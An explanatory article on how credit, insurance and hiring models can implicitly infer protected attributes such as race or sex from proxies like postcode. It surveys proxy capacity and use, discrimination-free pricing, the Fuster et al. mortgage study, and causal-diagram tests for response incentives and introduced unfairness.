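# Sensitive attributes as intermediate steps in model reasoning

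## What does it mean for a sensitive attribute to be an intermediate step?

A sensitive attribute, or protected attribute, is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability whose use in decisions is restricted by law or morality. A machine-learning model can learn to compute such an attribute on the way to predicting something else, even if nobody supplied it or asked for it. Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers that include their postcode, school, spending and whether they repaid their loan, but not their race. It trains a model on these records only to predict repayment, then uses it to score new applicants. Between the inputs and the score, the model may compute a quantity that is high for most Black applicants and low for most white ones, and the score may depend on that quantity. Race would then be an intermediate step in predicting repayment.

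All three of the bank's inputs can carry information about race. Postcode is the most familiar example. Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues note in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) that an address reveals much about a person's ethnicity in cities where ethnic groups live apart.

The *Assurance of Discontinuance*, a 2025 settlement between the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office and the student-loan company Earnest, concerns a scoring model that, until September 2017, used the average loan default rate at each applicant's college. The office alleged that this variable penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest denies the allegations. People had picked the model's variables and weights by hand, so the case illustrates how a school variable can carry information about race, but it isn't evidence about what a model learns by itself.

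*Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories* (Berke, Pentland and colleagues, 2025) tested how well spending predicts sensitive attributes. It used the purchases of 4,248 US customers, recording only whether each customer had bought anything in each of 1,619 product categories. From this data alone, a simple model could identify Black customers with an AUC of 0.81. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random person who has the attribute above a random person who lacks it; guessing gives 0.5.) For sex, the AUC was about 0.9. No single product revealed a customer's race. Customers who bought pickles, for instance, were somewhat more likely to be white, and the model combined many such weak signals. These models were trained to predict race, though, and the bank's model has a different task, so the result shows only that purchase histories contain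 this information.

### Some vocabulary

A model's features are the recorded facts it takes as input, and its target is the outcome it predicts. In the lending case, the features are postcode, school and spending, and the target is repayment. Training automatically adjusts the numbers inside the model until its predictions for many past cases come close to the known outcomes. The training objective is the quantity that these adjustments are meant to improve. For the bank, that is accuracy in predicting repayment. The objective has no term for race, so training neither rewards nor penalizes a model for tracking race as such.

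Many current models are neural networks, which process their inputs in layers. Each layer turns one long list of numbers into another, and the last one yields the score. The numbers in between are the model's internal activations. A representation is a pattern in those activations that corresponds to some property of the case at hand, such as "lives in a city" or "is over sixty". It may sit in one unit of the network or spread across hundreds. (Researchers who study the insides of networks often call such a pattern a "feature" too. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define the word that way. The bank's features are inputs and nothing more.)

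Researchers find out what a layer represents by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the layer's activations. To learn what the layer does, they use an intervention, which means changing an input or an activation and checking whether the output changes.

A proxy is a feature, or a combination of features, that stands in for a protected attribute. People use the word loosely, but *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) breaks the concept into its elements. The ones that matter most for an intermediate step are capacity, use and what can be called instrumental origin. They are easy to confuse, which leads to a good deal of muddled argument about biased models.

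### Capacity: the attribute can be read from the model

Proxy capacity is how well one can recover a protected attribute from a feature or an internal variable. It is a matter of degree and depends on the population. Tschantz imagines a variable that is uncorrelated with the attribute worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. Whether this variable has proxy capacity for a lender depends on where the lender does business.

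A combination of features can also reveal a sensitive attribute when each feature alone reveals little. For example, the language a family speaks at home is limited evidence of whether they are immigrants unless one also knows which country they live in. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a framework for screening model inputs, distinguishes "simple" proxies, which are single features, from "complex" proxies, which are sets of features that jointly reveal the attribute. A network that mixes all its inputs at every layer is well suited to forming complex proxies.

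Capacity alone is weak grounds for objecting to a model. Tschantz observes that almost any interesting fact about a person correlates at least slightly with race. A rule against capacity would therefore forbid nearly every model.

### Use: the output depends on it

Proxy use is the extent to which the model's output depends on the variable. (The formal definitions differ in ways that matter later.) Capacity does not imply use. Suppose a probe recovers race quite well from a middle layer of the bank's network because that layer still carries the postcode more or less intact, but the later layers use only the number of times the applicant went overdrawn. Replacing the postcode information with noise would then leave every score unchanged, even though that information is what lets the probe recover race.

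*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports this in image models that count objects. The experimenters probed the activations at particular image positions and also swapped those activations for others. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the positions where the objects were, but swapping those activations no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, swapping flipped the prediction even though probes could recover little about the count. A probe can therefore miss information that affects the prediction, as well as find information that doesn't. Counting objects is very different from judging borrowers, but nothing in the result depends on the subject matter, and Barez and colleagues treat it as settled that a probe without an intervention gives only correlational evidence.

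### Instrumental origin: it was learned because it helps

A model's score may depend on a variable that tracks race, even if the link to race isn't why the model acquired that dependence. For example, the bank's manager might have written in a penalty for certain neighbourhoods out of dislike for the people who live there, in which case the dependence didn't come from training. The more interesting case is when training produced the dependence, but for a reason other than the variable's link to race.

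Suppose the bank lends in two postcodes, Eastside and Westside. Three quarters of its Eastside borrowers are Black, as are one quarter of its Westside borrowers. Its records show that 82.5 per cent of borrowers in Eastside repay, compared with 87.5 per cent in Westside. Any reasonable model trained on these records will score Westside higher. Two different towns could have produced them. In the first, Eastside is poorer, and people there repay at 82.5 per cent whatever their race. In the second, Black borrowers repay at 80 per cent and white borrowers at 90 per cent in both postcodes, perhaps because local employers lay off Black workers first, and this produces the same postcode averages.

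The bank doesn't record race, so its data are the same in both towns, and so is its model. In the second town, postcode is useful to the model only because it tracks race. In the first, it would be just as useful if both postcodes had the same racial mix. Inspecting the finished model can't show which town it came from. To find out, one needs information about race and about the world the data came from.

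Real postcodes carry information about both race and other things. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) describes a bank much like this one and expects that postcode would still predict repayment to a significant degree after controlling for race, because it also tracks wealth and income. She contrasts this with an example from the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, in which a life insurer's model uses membership of a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims only because it correlates with having the genes for the disease.

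Tschantz suggests testing for origin experimentally by training the same algorithm on several data sets, some in which the proxy reveals the attribute and some in which it doesn't, and seeing whether the resulting models differ in their reliance on the proxy. He also notes that there are many ways to remove this information from a data set, none of them standard, and that the test's result can depend on which one is used.

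A variable is an instrumental intermediate when it tracks a protected attribute, it affects the output, and the model learned it because it helps with some other objective.

### Given, inferred or named

Unlike in the lending case, race can also be stated openly in the input. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (2026), 18 language models rated applicants for credit, jobs and rented housing from 0 to 100 while the applicants' sex, race, age and education varied. Sixteen models favoured women for credit and 14 favoured Black applicants. Testing whether a model uses an attribute is fairly easy in this set-up, because one can change the word for that attribute and leave everything else the same.

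When a model infers a sensitive attribute silently, there is no word to change. Group membership can also be hard to establish, and a probe for race needs examples whose race is known. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) examines 125,345 applications to an online lender that is legally barred from collecting protected characteristics. To make an audit possible, the platform used a standard statistical method to estimate each applicant's race from their surname, and it estimated sex from first names. The lending model may be making the same kind of inference unintentionally.

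Some inputs give only indirect information about a sensitive attribute. For example, the prompt in *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models as mortgage underwriters, leaves out the applicant's race but gives the percentage of minority residents in the surrounding census tract.

The remaining possibility is that the model names the attribute in its written reasoning. Language models can explain their decisions in words, but the explanation is not necessarily a record of the calculation. In the same mortgage prompt, the model has to give a decision and, after a denial, choose reasons from a list of nine codes, such as credit history, collateral or insufficient cash. No code mentions the neighbourhood, so if the minority percentage did affect a decision, the closest to a truthful answer would be "Other". Human underwriters have had the same problem. According to the Massachusetts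 Attorney General's Office, Earnest's staff chose their reasons for refusal from a drop-down menu that lacked, in various versions, some of the educational variables its models relied on, and staff who could not find the real reason selected a different one. A model can also mention an applicant's race and then give the same score it would have given anyway.

### Why the question is hard

Two main ideas in discrimination law are relevant to the bank's model. Disparate treatment, which European law calls direct discrimination, is treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact, or indirect discrimination in Europe, occurs when a neutral rule burdens one group more without adequate justification. An instrumental intermediate does not clearly fit either category. The bank has applied one formula to everybody and has never recorded anyone's race, which resembles a neutral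 rule, but a stand-in for race may be affecting the scores. The law is also changing. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2026) has amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, to remove liability for disparate impact. As Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Fair Lending Model*, the amendment does not resolve whether the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and courts have consistently found that it does.

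Hellman argues that race and sex help to predict many of the things that banks and employers reasonably want to know, although courts sometimes talk as though protected attributes were useless for prediction. A well-trained model may therefore have reason to track these attributes, and a ban on using them may make its predictions less accurate. Hellman adds that the law restricts their use whether or not it is rational. Regulation B, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), prohibits creditors from considering race or sex "in any aspect of a credit transaction", with no exception for cases where doing so would improve the forecast, but the CFPB's official commentary allows the use of age in a statistically sound scoring system. In Europe, Weerts and colleagues cite the *Test-Achats* case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against using gender to set insurance premiums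 even though gender helps to predict claims.

So the bank is not allowed to exploit the fact that makes race useful to a procedure optimized only for accuracy. The usual safeguard is to vet the inputs. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 people in and around US lending and found that firms check a model's features for protected characteristics and their close correlates, often sorting the variables into green, yellow and red lists. Firms also check how the riskiest models' results differ between groups. But a quantity that a network computes from school and spending is not an input, so it will not appear on these lists. Removing suspicious inputs may not prevent the network from computing it either. Hellman writes that if postcode is forbidden, the algorithm will find other traits that correlate with race, perhaps slightly less well, and if those are forbidden, it will find more.

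## Why does a model that never sees an attribute act as if it had inferred it?

Hellman predicts that an algorithm that cannot use one correlate of race will use others. This follows from the arithmetic of averages. Suppose that 30 per cent of a bank's borrowers in one group default on their loans and 10 per cent in another, and that each group's rate is the same wherever its members live. The bank lends in two postcodes of equal size. The higher-risk group makes up 80 per cent of borrowers in the first and 20 per cent in the second. The bank records postcodes and defaults, but not groups.

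Of 1,000 borrowers in the first postcode, about 800 belong to the higher-risk group, and 240 of those default. The other 200 add 20 defaults, for a total of 260 and a rate of 0.26. The same calculation for the second postcode gives 60 plus 80 defaults, a rate of 0.14. A model trained to minimise squared error, a common choice, will end up predicting these two rates, because the average of a set of outcomes is the single number with the smallest mean squared distance from them.

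A borrower from the higher-risk group has a risk of 0.3 wherever they live. The model estimates that borrower's risk as 0.26 in one postcode and 0.14 in the other, only because the mix of groups differs between the postcodes.

### The weighting identity

The same sum works for any number of inputs and groups. Write Y for the target (1 for default, 0 for repayment), x for everything the model sees about a person, and a for the person's group. E[Y | x] is then the average of Y among people with inputs x, which for a yes-or-no outcome is just the proportion who default. To find it, sort these people by group, take the average within each group, and weight each average by the group's share:

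E[Y | x] = Σₐ E[Y | x, a] · P(a | x)

The sum runs over the groups. E[Y | x, a] is the prediction for someone with inputs x who is known to belong to group a, and P(a | x) is the chance that someone with those inputs belongs to group a. For the first postcode, the sum is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.26.

So the best prediction from x alone equals the average of the risks for each group, weighted by the applicant's chance of belonging to each group. This follows from the tower property, a standard result in probability theory, and it holds even if the model never estimates those chances. *Discrimination-free insurance pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) uses the tower property to explain how an insurer that ignores gender can still end up basing its prices on it.

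The identity holds for any attribute, even star sign, so it isn't enough to show that a model is doing anything objectionable. Blending over star signs has no effect, because people with the same inputs default at the same rate whatever their sign. In the formula, this means E[Y | x, a] has the same value, m(x), for every a. Since the weights P(a | x) add up to 1, the right-hand side equals m(x) whatever the weights are. Such an attribute has no residual predictive value, meaning that it adds no information about the target once the other inputs are known. If this were true of race, a postcode's racial mix could change completely without changing the prediction for anyone who lives there.

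The effect also disappears if the inputs carry no information about the attribute. If both postcodes were split evenly between the two groups, the model would predict 0.20 for each postcode, even though the groups still defaulted at rates of 0.3 and 0.1. The attribute would still have plenty of residual predictive value, but the model could not infer it from the postcode. These two conditions are easy to confuse, and Lindholm and colleagues do so when they remark in passing that if the inputs are independent of the attribute, the forecast that includes the attribute equals the one that leaves it out. The evenly split postcodes are a counterexample, since a forecast that included the group would still be 0.3 or 0.1. Their main argument does not depend on the remark.

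At the other extreme, the inputs reveal the attribute almost perfectly. If the two postcodes were nearly segregated, the blind model would predict close to 0.3 in one and 0.1 in the other, as it would if it were given the group. Lindholm and colleagues show that the blind prediction is the closest approximation to the fully informed one that the permitted inputs allow, and they expect it to get closer as those inputs reveal more about the attribute. Deleting the column for race therefore changes the predictions least when the remaining columns reveal the most about race.

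Adding inputs doesn't always make the problem worse. Extra data may help identify someone's group, but it may also explain why the groups differ. If the higher-risk group defaults more only because its members have less in savings, then once savings is an input, group membership no longer helps predict default, and neither does postcode as a proxy for group. Which effect is larger has to be tested, because it can't be determined from the number of inputs.

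### Taking the inference out of the prediction

P(a | x) is the part of the formula that lets postcode stand in for group. Lindholm and colleagues propose replacing it with weights that are the same for everybody, most simply each group's share of the whole population. In the example, each group makes up half of all borrowers and postcode has no effect of its own, so the prediction becomes 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.20 in both postcodes.

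They call the result the discrimination-free price. To calculate it, an insurer trains a model on all the data, including the protected attribute. For each customer, it then computes one price as if they were a woman and another as if they were a man. It averages the two using the fixed weights, regardless of the customer's actual gender.

In practice, an input usually also has some effect of its own. Lindholm and colleagues illustrate this with invented health-insurance data in which women claim more often than men and most smokers are women. The rates below are claims per unit of cover.

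| | Women's rate | Men's rate | Share who are women | Gender-blind rate | Discrimination-free rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers | 0.241 | 0.167 | 85% | 0.229 | 0.200 |
| Non-smokers | 0.214 | 0.159 | 30% | 0.176 | 0.184 |

The gender-blind insurer sees a difference of 0.053 between smokers and non-smokers, which the correction reduces to 0.016. Roughly 70 per cent of the apparent effect of smoking was the effect of being a woman, and the correction rightly keeps the rest. If men had been the smokers instead, their lower claims would have hidden part of the cost of smoking, and the correction would have raised the charge for it.

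The corrected prices bring in 110.77 for every 112 of claims, because when fixed weights replace the true ones, the average price no longer has to equal the average cost. The insurer can make up the shortfall by giving women a weight of 48.3 per cent instead of their actual share, 44.8 per cent. The correction also makes individual forecasts less accurate, since the blind prediction was already the best available from the permitted inputs.

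Lindholm and colleagues use "discrimination-free" narrowly, to mean that a price involves no inference of the sensitive attribute, and they set disparate impact aside. A health insurer that charges more for diabetes would still do so after the correction, even if diabetes were more common in one ethnic group, because diabetes itself raises costs. They contrast diabetes with a customer's native language, which may do little except reveal ethnicity. The correction would remove almost all of language's influence on the price.

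Economists had developed much the same procedure a decade earlier. *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (Pope and Sydnor, 2011) addresses contentious variables, such as zip codes and credit scores, that regulators might otherwise ban. Its method removes the proxy effect of such a variable and keeps the rest of its predictive power. In the smoking example, a ban on asking about smoking would discard the genuine difference of 0.016 along with the spurious part. Lindholm and colleagues, who describe the earlier procedure as essentially the same as theirs, add a probabilistic justification and a treatment of the revenue shortfall.

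The idea is easiest to see in a linear regression, which gives each input a coefficient, the amount by which the prediction changes when that input changes. If the attribute is missing, the coefficient on an input that correlates with it includes some of the attribute's effect. In the bank's data, when default is regressed on postcode alone, living in the first postcode adds 0.12 to the predicted risk. When the group is added as a second input, the coefficient on postcode falls to zero and membership of the higher-risk group gets a coefficient of 0.2. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) uses this as the basis of a test for insurers, which adds the protected attribute to the regression and checks whether the other coefficients change. The paper suggests that insurers could use the test to meet a demand by New York's financial regulator that they show their variables do not serve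 as proxies for protected classes.

### The need for the forbidden data

Both methods require information about the attribute they are meant to neutralize. The bank with branches in Eastside and Westside shows why, because its records fitted two towns equally well but the correct predictions differ between them. In the town where race makes no difference, the blind model's predicted default rates of 17.5 per cent for Eastside and 12.5 per cent for Westside need no correction, while in the town where only race matters, the corrected rate is 15 per cent for both postcodes, assuming they are the same size.

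Many companies lack data on sensitive attributes, and customers may not want to provide it. In *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022) propose a neural network for insurers that know the attribute for only some of their customers. The network takes only the permitted inputs, produces a separate price for each value of the attribute, and predicts the attribute where it is missing. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when the attribute was known for everyone, and much more accurate when the attribute was often missing and the ordinary network had to discard the incomplete records.

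Other recent work deals with attributes known only in altered or estimated form. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to data in which the attribute has been altered to protect privacy. Some insurance regulators anticipate that companies with no record of customers' race will infer it statistically, as the lending platform in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* did from surnames. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) examines what happens when an auditor uses inferred race in a regression as though it were actual race. This can distort the coefficient test above, because an error in the race variable affects its own coefficient and those of all the variables correlated with it.

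Even complete data are not enough for the method when a proxy reveals the attribute with certainty. Lindholm and colleagues imagine a questionnaire that includes "girls college degree" as an answer for education. The method needs a price for a man with that degree, but no such men exist. An insurer could assume that the gap between men and women is the same for every kind of degree, but no data could confirm this, so Lindholm and colleagues suggest dropping the education variable. Residual predictive value needs the same caution in this case, because gender adds nothing to the prediction once the degree is known, but only because the degree already reveals it.

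### How much of machine learning's advantage comes from race?

Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2020), in *Predictably Unequal?*, tried to measure the effect in US mortgages. They distinguish two ways a more powerful model can outperform an older one. One is flexibility, where the new model captures real relationships between the inputs and loan default that the old one was too rigid to fit. The other is triangulation, where the new model gets better at reconstructing an excluded characteristic, such as race, from the remaining inputs.

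A flexible model can produce the same predictions whether it is capturing an input's own relationship to default or using that input as a proxy for race. Suppose first that default is more common at both low and high values of the input, and that race has nothing to do with it. A straight-line model can't fit this pattern, but a flexible one can, and it gives worse scores to any group with more members at the extremes. Now suppose instead that the true relationship is a straight line, but one group defaults more at every value of the input and is overrepresented at both ends. The straight-line model can't exploit this, since the group is as common at the top as at the bottom. The flexible model can raise its predictions at both ends, where the group is concentrated, which produces the same curve as in the first case.

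Fuster and colleagues used 9.4 million mortgages from 2009 to 2013 and counted a borrower as having defaulted if they fell at least 90 days behind within three years. They compared logistic regression, the traditional method, with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Neither model was given the borrower's race. On loans held back from training, the forest's R², the share of variation in default it explained, was 14.3 per cent higher than the regression's, and its precision, the share of predicted defaults that were real, was 5.1 per cent higher.

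To find out how much of the forest's advantage came from triangulation, Fuster and colleagues gave race to the logistic regression. If the forest gained mostly by reconstructing race, telling the regression each borrower's race should recover most of that gain, but it recovered little. Of the total improvement between a regression without race and a forest with it, adding race to the regression accounted for 6.3 per cent measured by AUC, 3.4 per cent by R² and 9.1 per cent by precision. Letting the effects of the other inputs differ by race raised these shares to 8.3, 7.8 and 31.5 per cent. The rest came from switching to the forest. Fuster and colleagues conclude that the improvement is mostly due to the forest's flexibility, which is hard to dispute for AUC and R². The precision result supports this less strongly, since the regression could achieve nearly a third of the gain once it could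 use race freely.

They also reversed the steps, switching to the forest first and then adding race. In this order, race contributed 5.9 to 10.2 per cent of the improvement. This result is weaker evidence against triangulation, because adding race would also improve the forest little if it had already inferred most borrowers' race.

Fuster and colleagues also trained the same kinds of model to predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic. The forest reached an AUC of 0.753, compared with 0.749 for the better of the two logistic regressions. The difference in R² was much larger, 0.081 against 0.062, and they call the forest "strikingly better" at the task. On either measure, though, the models predicted race only moderately well. Their inputs included income, credit score, the size and terms of the loan, and the state, but no postcode, school or shopping history. A lender with purchase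 records like those Berke and colleagues studied might be able to triangulate race more accurately.

The study measures the extra triangulation that machine learning brings compared with the older logistic regression. The weighting identity applies to both models. Wherever race has a simple relationship with credit score or income, the logistic regression has already absorbed its effect, just as the coefficient on postcode did in the bank's data. So the results don't show that proxy effects in mortgage lending are small.

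A model's effect on borrowers is also separate from its accuracy. Fuster and colleagues simulated a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates using each model. With the forest, the share of Black applicants who got a loan rose from 77.7 to 79.3 per cent. Their average interest rate also rose, from 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points above the market average, while that of white non-Hispanic borrowers fell slightly relative to the market. The gap in rates therefore grew even though most of the gain in accuracy came from flexibility, so a widening racial gap is poor evidence that a model has got better at detecting race. Triangulation could also add very little to overall accuracy and still matter a good deal to the borrowers whose scores it changes. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2022 keeps the distinction between flexibility and triangulation.

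*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) later pointed to another source of inequality in credit scores, thin credit files. It found that VantageScore 3.0, a widely used US score, predicts default less reliably for groups that lenders have traditionally under-served. The cause was mainly thin files rather than a badly fitted model, so better prediction technology can't close the gap. Thin files also bear on triangulation, because residual predictive value depends on how much the other inputs leave unexplained, which may be a lot when the file is thin.

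Insurance researchers are now working on ways to measure the proxy effect within a single pricing model, without comparing it to an older one. *Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) reports that Lindholm and colleagues have turned to variance-based sensitivities, statistics that divide up the variation in a model's output by source. As with the coefficient test, the size of the effect they measure will depend on the insurer's customers and data.

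### An identity about outputs

The identity relates a model's inputs to its predictions without describing the calculation in between. The bank's model could be a table with two rows, one for each postcode, containing 0.26 and 0.14. Its predictions would satisfy the formula exactly, even though the table has no entry for the probability of belonging to a group.

The score itself could be considered such an entry in this example, but only because postcode has no effect of its own on default. Every prediction equals 0.1 plus 0.2 times the probability of belonging to the higher-risk group, so anyone who knew the two groups' default rates could calculate that probability from the score. When the inputs also affect default in other ways, people with quite different probabilities of belonging to the group can receive the same score, so the probability can no longer be calculated from the score.

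Lindholm and colleagues say that the inference takes place implicitly, through correlation, and that the insurer need not have any data on the attribute. Their multi-task network does contain an explicit estimate of each customer's protected attribute, because they designed it to produce one and trained it on examples. An ordinary network is trained only to predict claims or defaults. It might form an internal estimate of race and use it to calculate the score, or it might reach the same score through many small adjustments for postcode, school and spending, none of which tracks race particularly well. If two networks that work in these different ways give every applicant the same score, the only way to tell them apart is to examine their activations.

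## Which causal structures reward a model for tracking the attribute?

Measuring an attribute's residual predictive value or how much the inputs reveal about it requires data on the attribute, which the bank doesn't have. But people often know some of the causes involved, such as that segregation affects where families live or that a school affects its pupils' grades. With a causal diagram, a developer can turn this knowledge into a test to apply before training a model.

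### Diagrams and counterfactuals

In a causal diagram, each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from each cause to its direct effect. Consider three nodes:

race → high school → university grade

This diagram assumes that race affects which school a student attends, that the school affects the student's grade, and that nothing else connects race with the grade. The last assumption matters most, because it implies that race doesn't help predict grades among students from the same school. In the usual terminology, knowing the school blocks the path between race and grade.

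With an equation for each node, one can also work out what would have happened to a particular person if their sensitive attribute had been different. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (Valério, Zerva and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hypothetical tax authority that predicts fraud from income. In the example, a person's income, on a scale from 0 to 1, is 0.5, plus 0.2 for locals as opposed to immigrants, plus a personal term for everything else. Bob is a local with an income of 0.9, so his personal term is 0.2. If he had been an immigrant with the same personal term, his income would have been 0.7.

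Counterfactual fairness requires the model to treat Bob the same in both cases. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, define it as follows:

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here Ŷ is the prediction, A the protected attribute, X the other recorded facts and U the personal terms. The subscript A←a′ means that the attribute is set to a′ and the variables it affects change accordingly. The equation must hold for every person, every prediction y and every alternative value a′. It compares Bob with himself with a different attribute value, not with an immigrant who actually earns 0.9. A fraud model therefore fails if it gives Bob a higher risk at 0.7 than at 0.9, even if it has no data on nationality. The simplest way to pass is to use only variables that the attribute does not affect, directly or indirectly.

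Counterfactual fairness is a demanding standard. Suppose prejudiced employers turn away some Black applicants, who then default on their loans because they are unemployed. Kusner and colleagues point out that even a perfect forecast of default would be counterfactually unfair, because some of those borrowers would have repaid had they been white.

Withholding the attribute can also cause the failure. Kusner and colleagues describe a car insurer in a world where aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents, and where members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no worse than anyone else:

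race → red car ← aggressive driving → accidents

Suppose a driver's taste for red equals their aggressiveness, plus one point if they belong to that race. An insurer that knows the driver's race can subtract the point and recover aggressiveness exactly. An insurer that doesn't know it will overcharge members of that race. The car's colour is a collider, a node where two arrows meet. Unlike the school in the first diagram, a collider opens a closed path when its value is known. Race and aggressiveness are unrelated among drivers as a whole, but they are related among owners of red cars, because a red car is weaker evidence of aggression in someone whose race already helps explain the choice of colour.

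### The test for a response incentive

Counterfactual fairness is a property of a finished model, whereas Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, ask which properties a training objective favours. They add nodes to the causal diagram for the prediction, which has an arrow from each input, and the reward, which here is accuracy. A model responds to a variable if changing that variable would change the prediction in at least one possible case. The variable has a response incentive if a model must respond to it to earn the highest expected reward its inputs allow. The term "incentive" does not imply that the model wants anything.

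The test has three steps:

1. Draw the diagram, including the prediction and the reward.
2. For each input, check whether it has an open path to the reward once the other inputs and the prediction are known. If it has none, it can't improve the prediction, so delete its arrow to the prediction.
3. Look for a chain of arrows, all pointing forwards, from the protected attribute to the prediction.

A response incentive requires a chain. If the diagram has one, at least one set of numbers consistent with the diagram produces the incentive, though others may not.

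Everitt and colleagues apply this to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. They assume that race affects which high school a student attends, the school affects the quality of the student's education, and education affects the grade. Gender affects none of these. They remove the arrow from gender to the prediction because gender has no open path to the grade, but keep the arrow from high school because it has an open path through education. The remaining graph includes the chain race → high school → prediction, so a response incentive on race is possible. A badly trained model might still use gender, but doing so can't improve expected accuracy.

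If the model no longer sees the high school, gender is its only remaining input, and the arrow from gender to the prediction is removed for the same reason as before. No arrows then lead to the prediction, so there is no response incentive on race either. Everitt and colleagues present this as the way to redesign the system. In this example, the redesign greatly reduces accuracy, because the university can do no better than predict the same grade for everybody.

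They also prove that all optimal models are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive. So where the incentive exists, better training won't remove the unfairness. Removing it requires changing the inputs or the objective, or accepting a less accurate model. Where the incentive doesn't exist, at least one optimal model is counterfactually fair, although training may find an unfair one.

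### Responding to race and tracking it

In the first admissions diagram, the best model's prediction responds to race, but adding race as an input would not improve it. A change of race would change the school and therefore the prediction, but the school already carries all the information about race that is relevant to the grade. Everitt and colleagues distinguish responding to a variable from benefiting from it as an input by using an older concept, value of information. A variable has value of information if adding it to the inputs would raise the best achievable reward. For a model trained to predict, this is close to residual predictive value. Race has no value of information in the first diagram but has some in the second, where the model no longer has the school as an input and its remaining input carries no information about race.

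A response incentive alone therefore doesn't show that training rewards an instrumental intermediate. In the example of the bank that lends in Eastside and Westside, suppose segregation makes race a cause of postcode in both of the towns that fit the bank's records. Postcode improves the forecast in both towns, so the test finds the chain race → postcode → score in each. But race has value of information only in the town where layoffs hit Black workers first.

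### When predictions are more unequal than the labels

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, arrive at similar conditions from another direction. They ask when a model's predictions will differ between groups by more than the labels, the outcomes it learned from. Their measure is introduced total variation:

ITV = |E[Ŷ | a₁] − E[Ŷ | a₀]| − |E[Y | a₁] − E[Y | a₀]|

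The first term is the gap between the two groups' average predictions, and the second is the gap between their average outcomes. If ITV is positive, the model has introduced inequality.

In one invented example, an employer uses applicants' degrees to predict whether they will pass a hiring test. Eighty per cent of the men have degrees in maths and the rest in statistics, while for women the proportions are reversed. Maths graduates pass 51 per cent of the time and statistics graduates 49 per cent. Men's pass rate is therefore 1.2 percentage points higher than women's.

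The size of the gap in the predictions depends on the loss function, the formula that training uses to score errors. Zero-one loss counts wrong yes-or-no answers. The best model under this loss predicts that every maths graduate will pass and every statistics graduate will fail, so it passes 80 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women. The gap is then 0.6 and ITV is 0.588. Under mean squared error, the best model predicts 0.51 for maths graduates and 0.49 for statistics graduates, so the gap remains 0.012 and ITV is zero.

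Ashurst and colleagues prove a graphical condition for each case. If any loss function is allowed, a diagram allows an incentive for positive ITV exactly when some useful input is statistically connected to the attribute, which is easy to satisfy. For losses whose best prediction is the expected outcome, such as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), the attribute must also be missing from the inputs and have an open path to the reward once the inputs are known, which is the graphical condition for value of information. The hiring test fails the open-path requirement because the degree blocks the only path from gender to the result, so Ashurst and colleagues conclude that the predictor lacks an incentive to infer gender.

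Their second example meets all the requirements. A music school predicts who will pass its final test from the result of an initial test that is biased against women. Half of each sex have high aptitude. Of these students, 95 per cent pass the final test, compared with 5 per cent of the others. On the initial test, all high-aptitude men pass but only 90 per cent of high-aptitude women do, along with 5 per cent of low-aptitude students of either sex. The diagram has the same shape as the one for red cars:

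sex → initial test ← aptitude → final test

The table gives the best predictions under squared error, worked out from these figures.

| Initial test | Share of men | Share of women | Prediction without sex | Prediction for men, sex known | Prediction for women, sex known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 52.5% | 47.5% | 0.905 | 0.907 | 0.903 |
| Failed | 47.5% | 52.5% | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.136 |

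Men and women pass the final test equally often, so the average label is the same for both. The blind model still predicts an average of 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women. A woman who fails the initial test may well be talented, while a man who fails it never is, but the blind model has to give them the same score. If the model is also given sex as an input, both averages are 0.5.

More generally, if the attribute is among the inputs and the model is trained with a loss like squared error, no diagram allows an incentive for positive ITV. Some individuals can still lose out. For example, women who passed the initial test get 0.903 instead of 0.905 because the test measures women's aptitude less accurately.

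The guarantee also fails when a cut-off is applied to the predictions. If the employer in the first example accepts everyone with a predicted chance of at least a half, the gap of 0.6 returns. Plecko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give a starker example in which a cut-off turns past hiring rates of 49 per cent for women and 51 per cent for men into 0 and 100 per cent. They developed a method to distinguish the part of a gap that comes from the outcomes and the part that the cut-off adds. Using it on court records from Broward County, Florida, they found that applying a 50 per cent cut-off to a commercial reoffending score had a pronounced effect on the racial gap along every causal path they examined.

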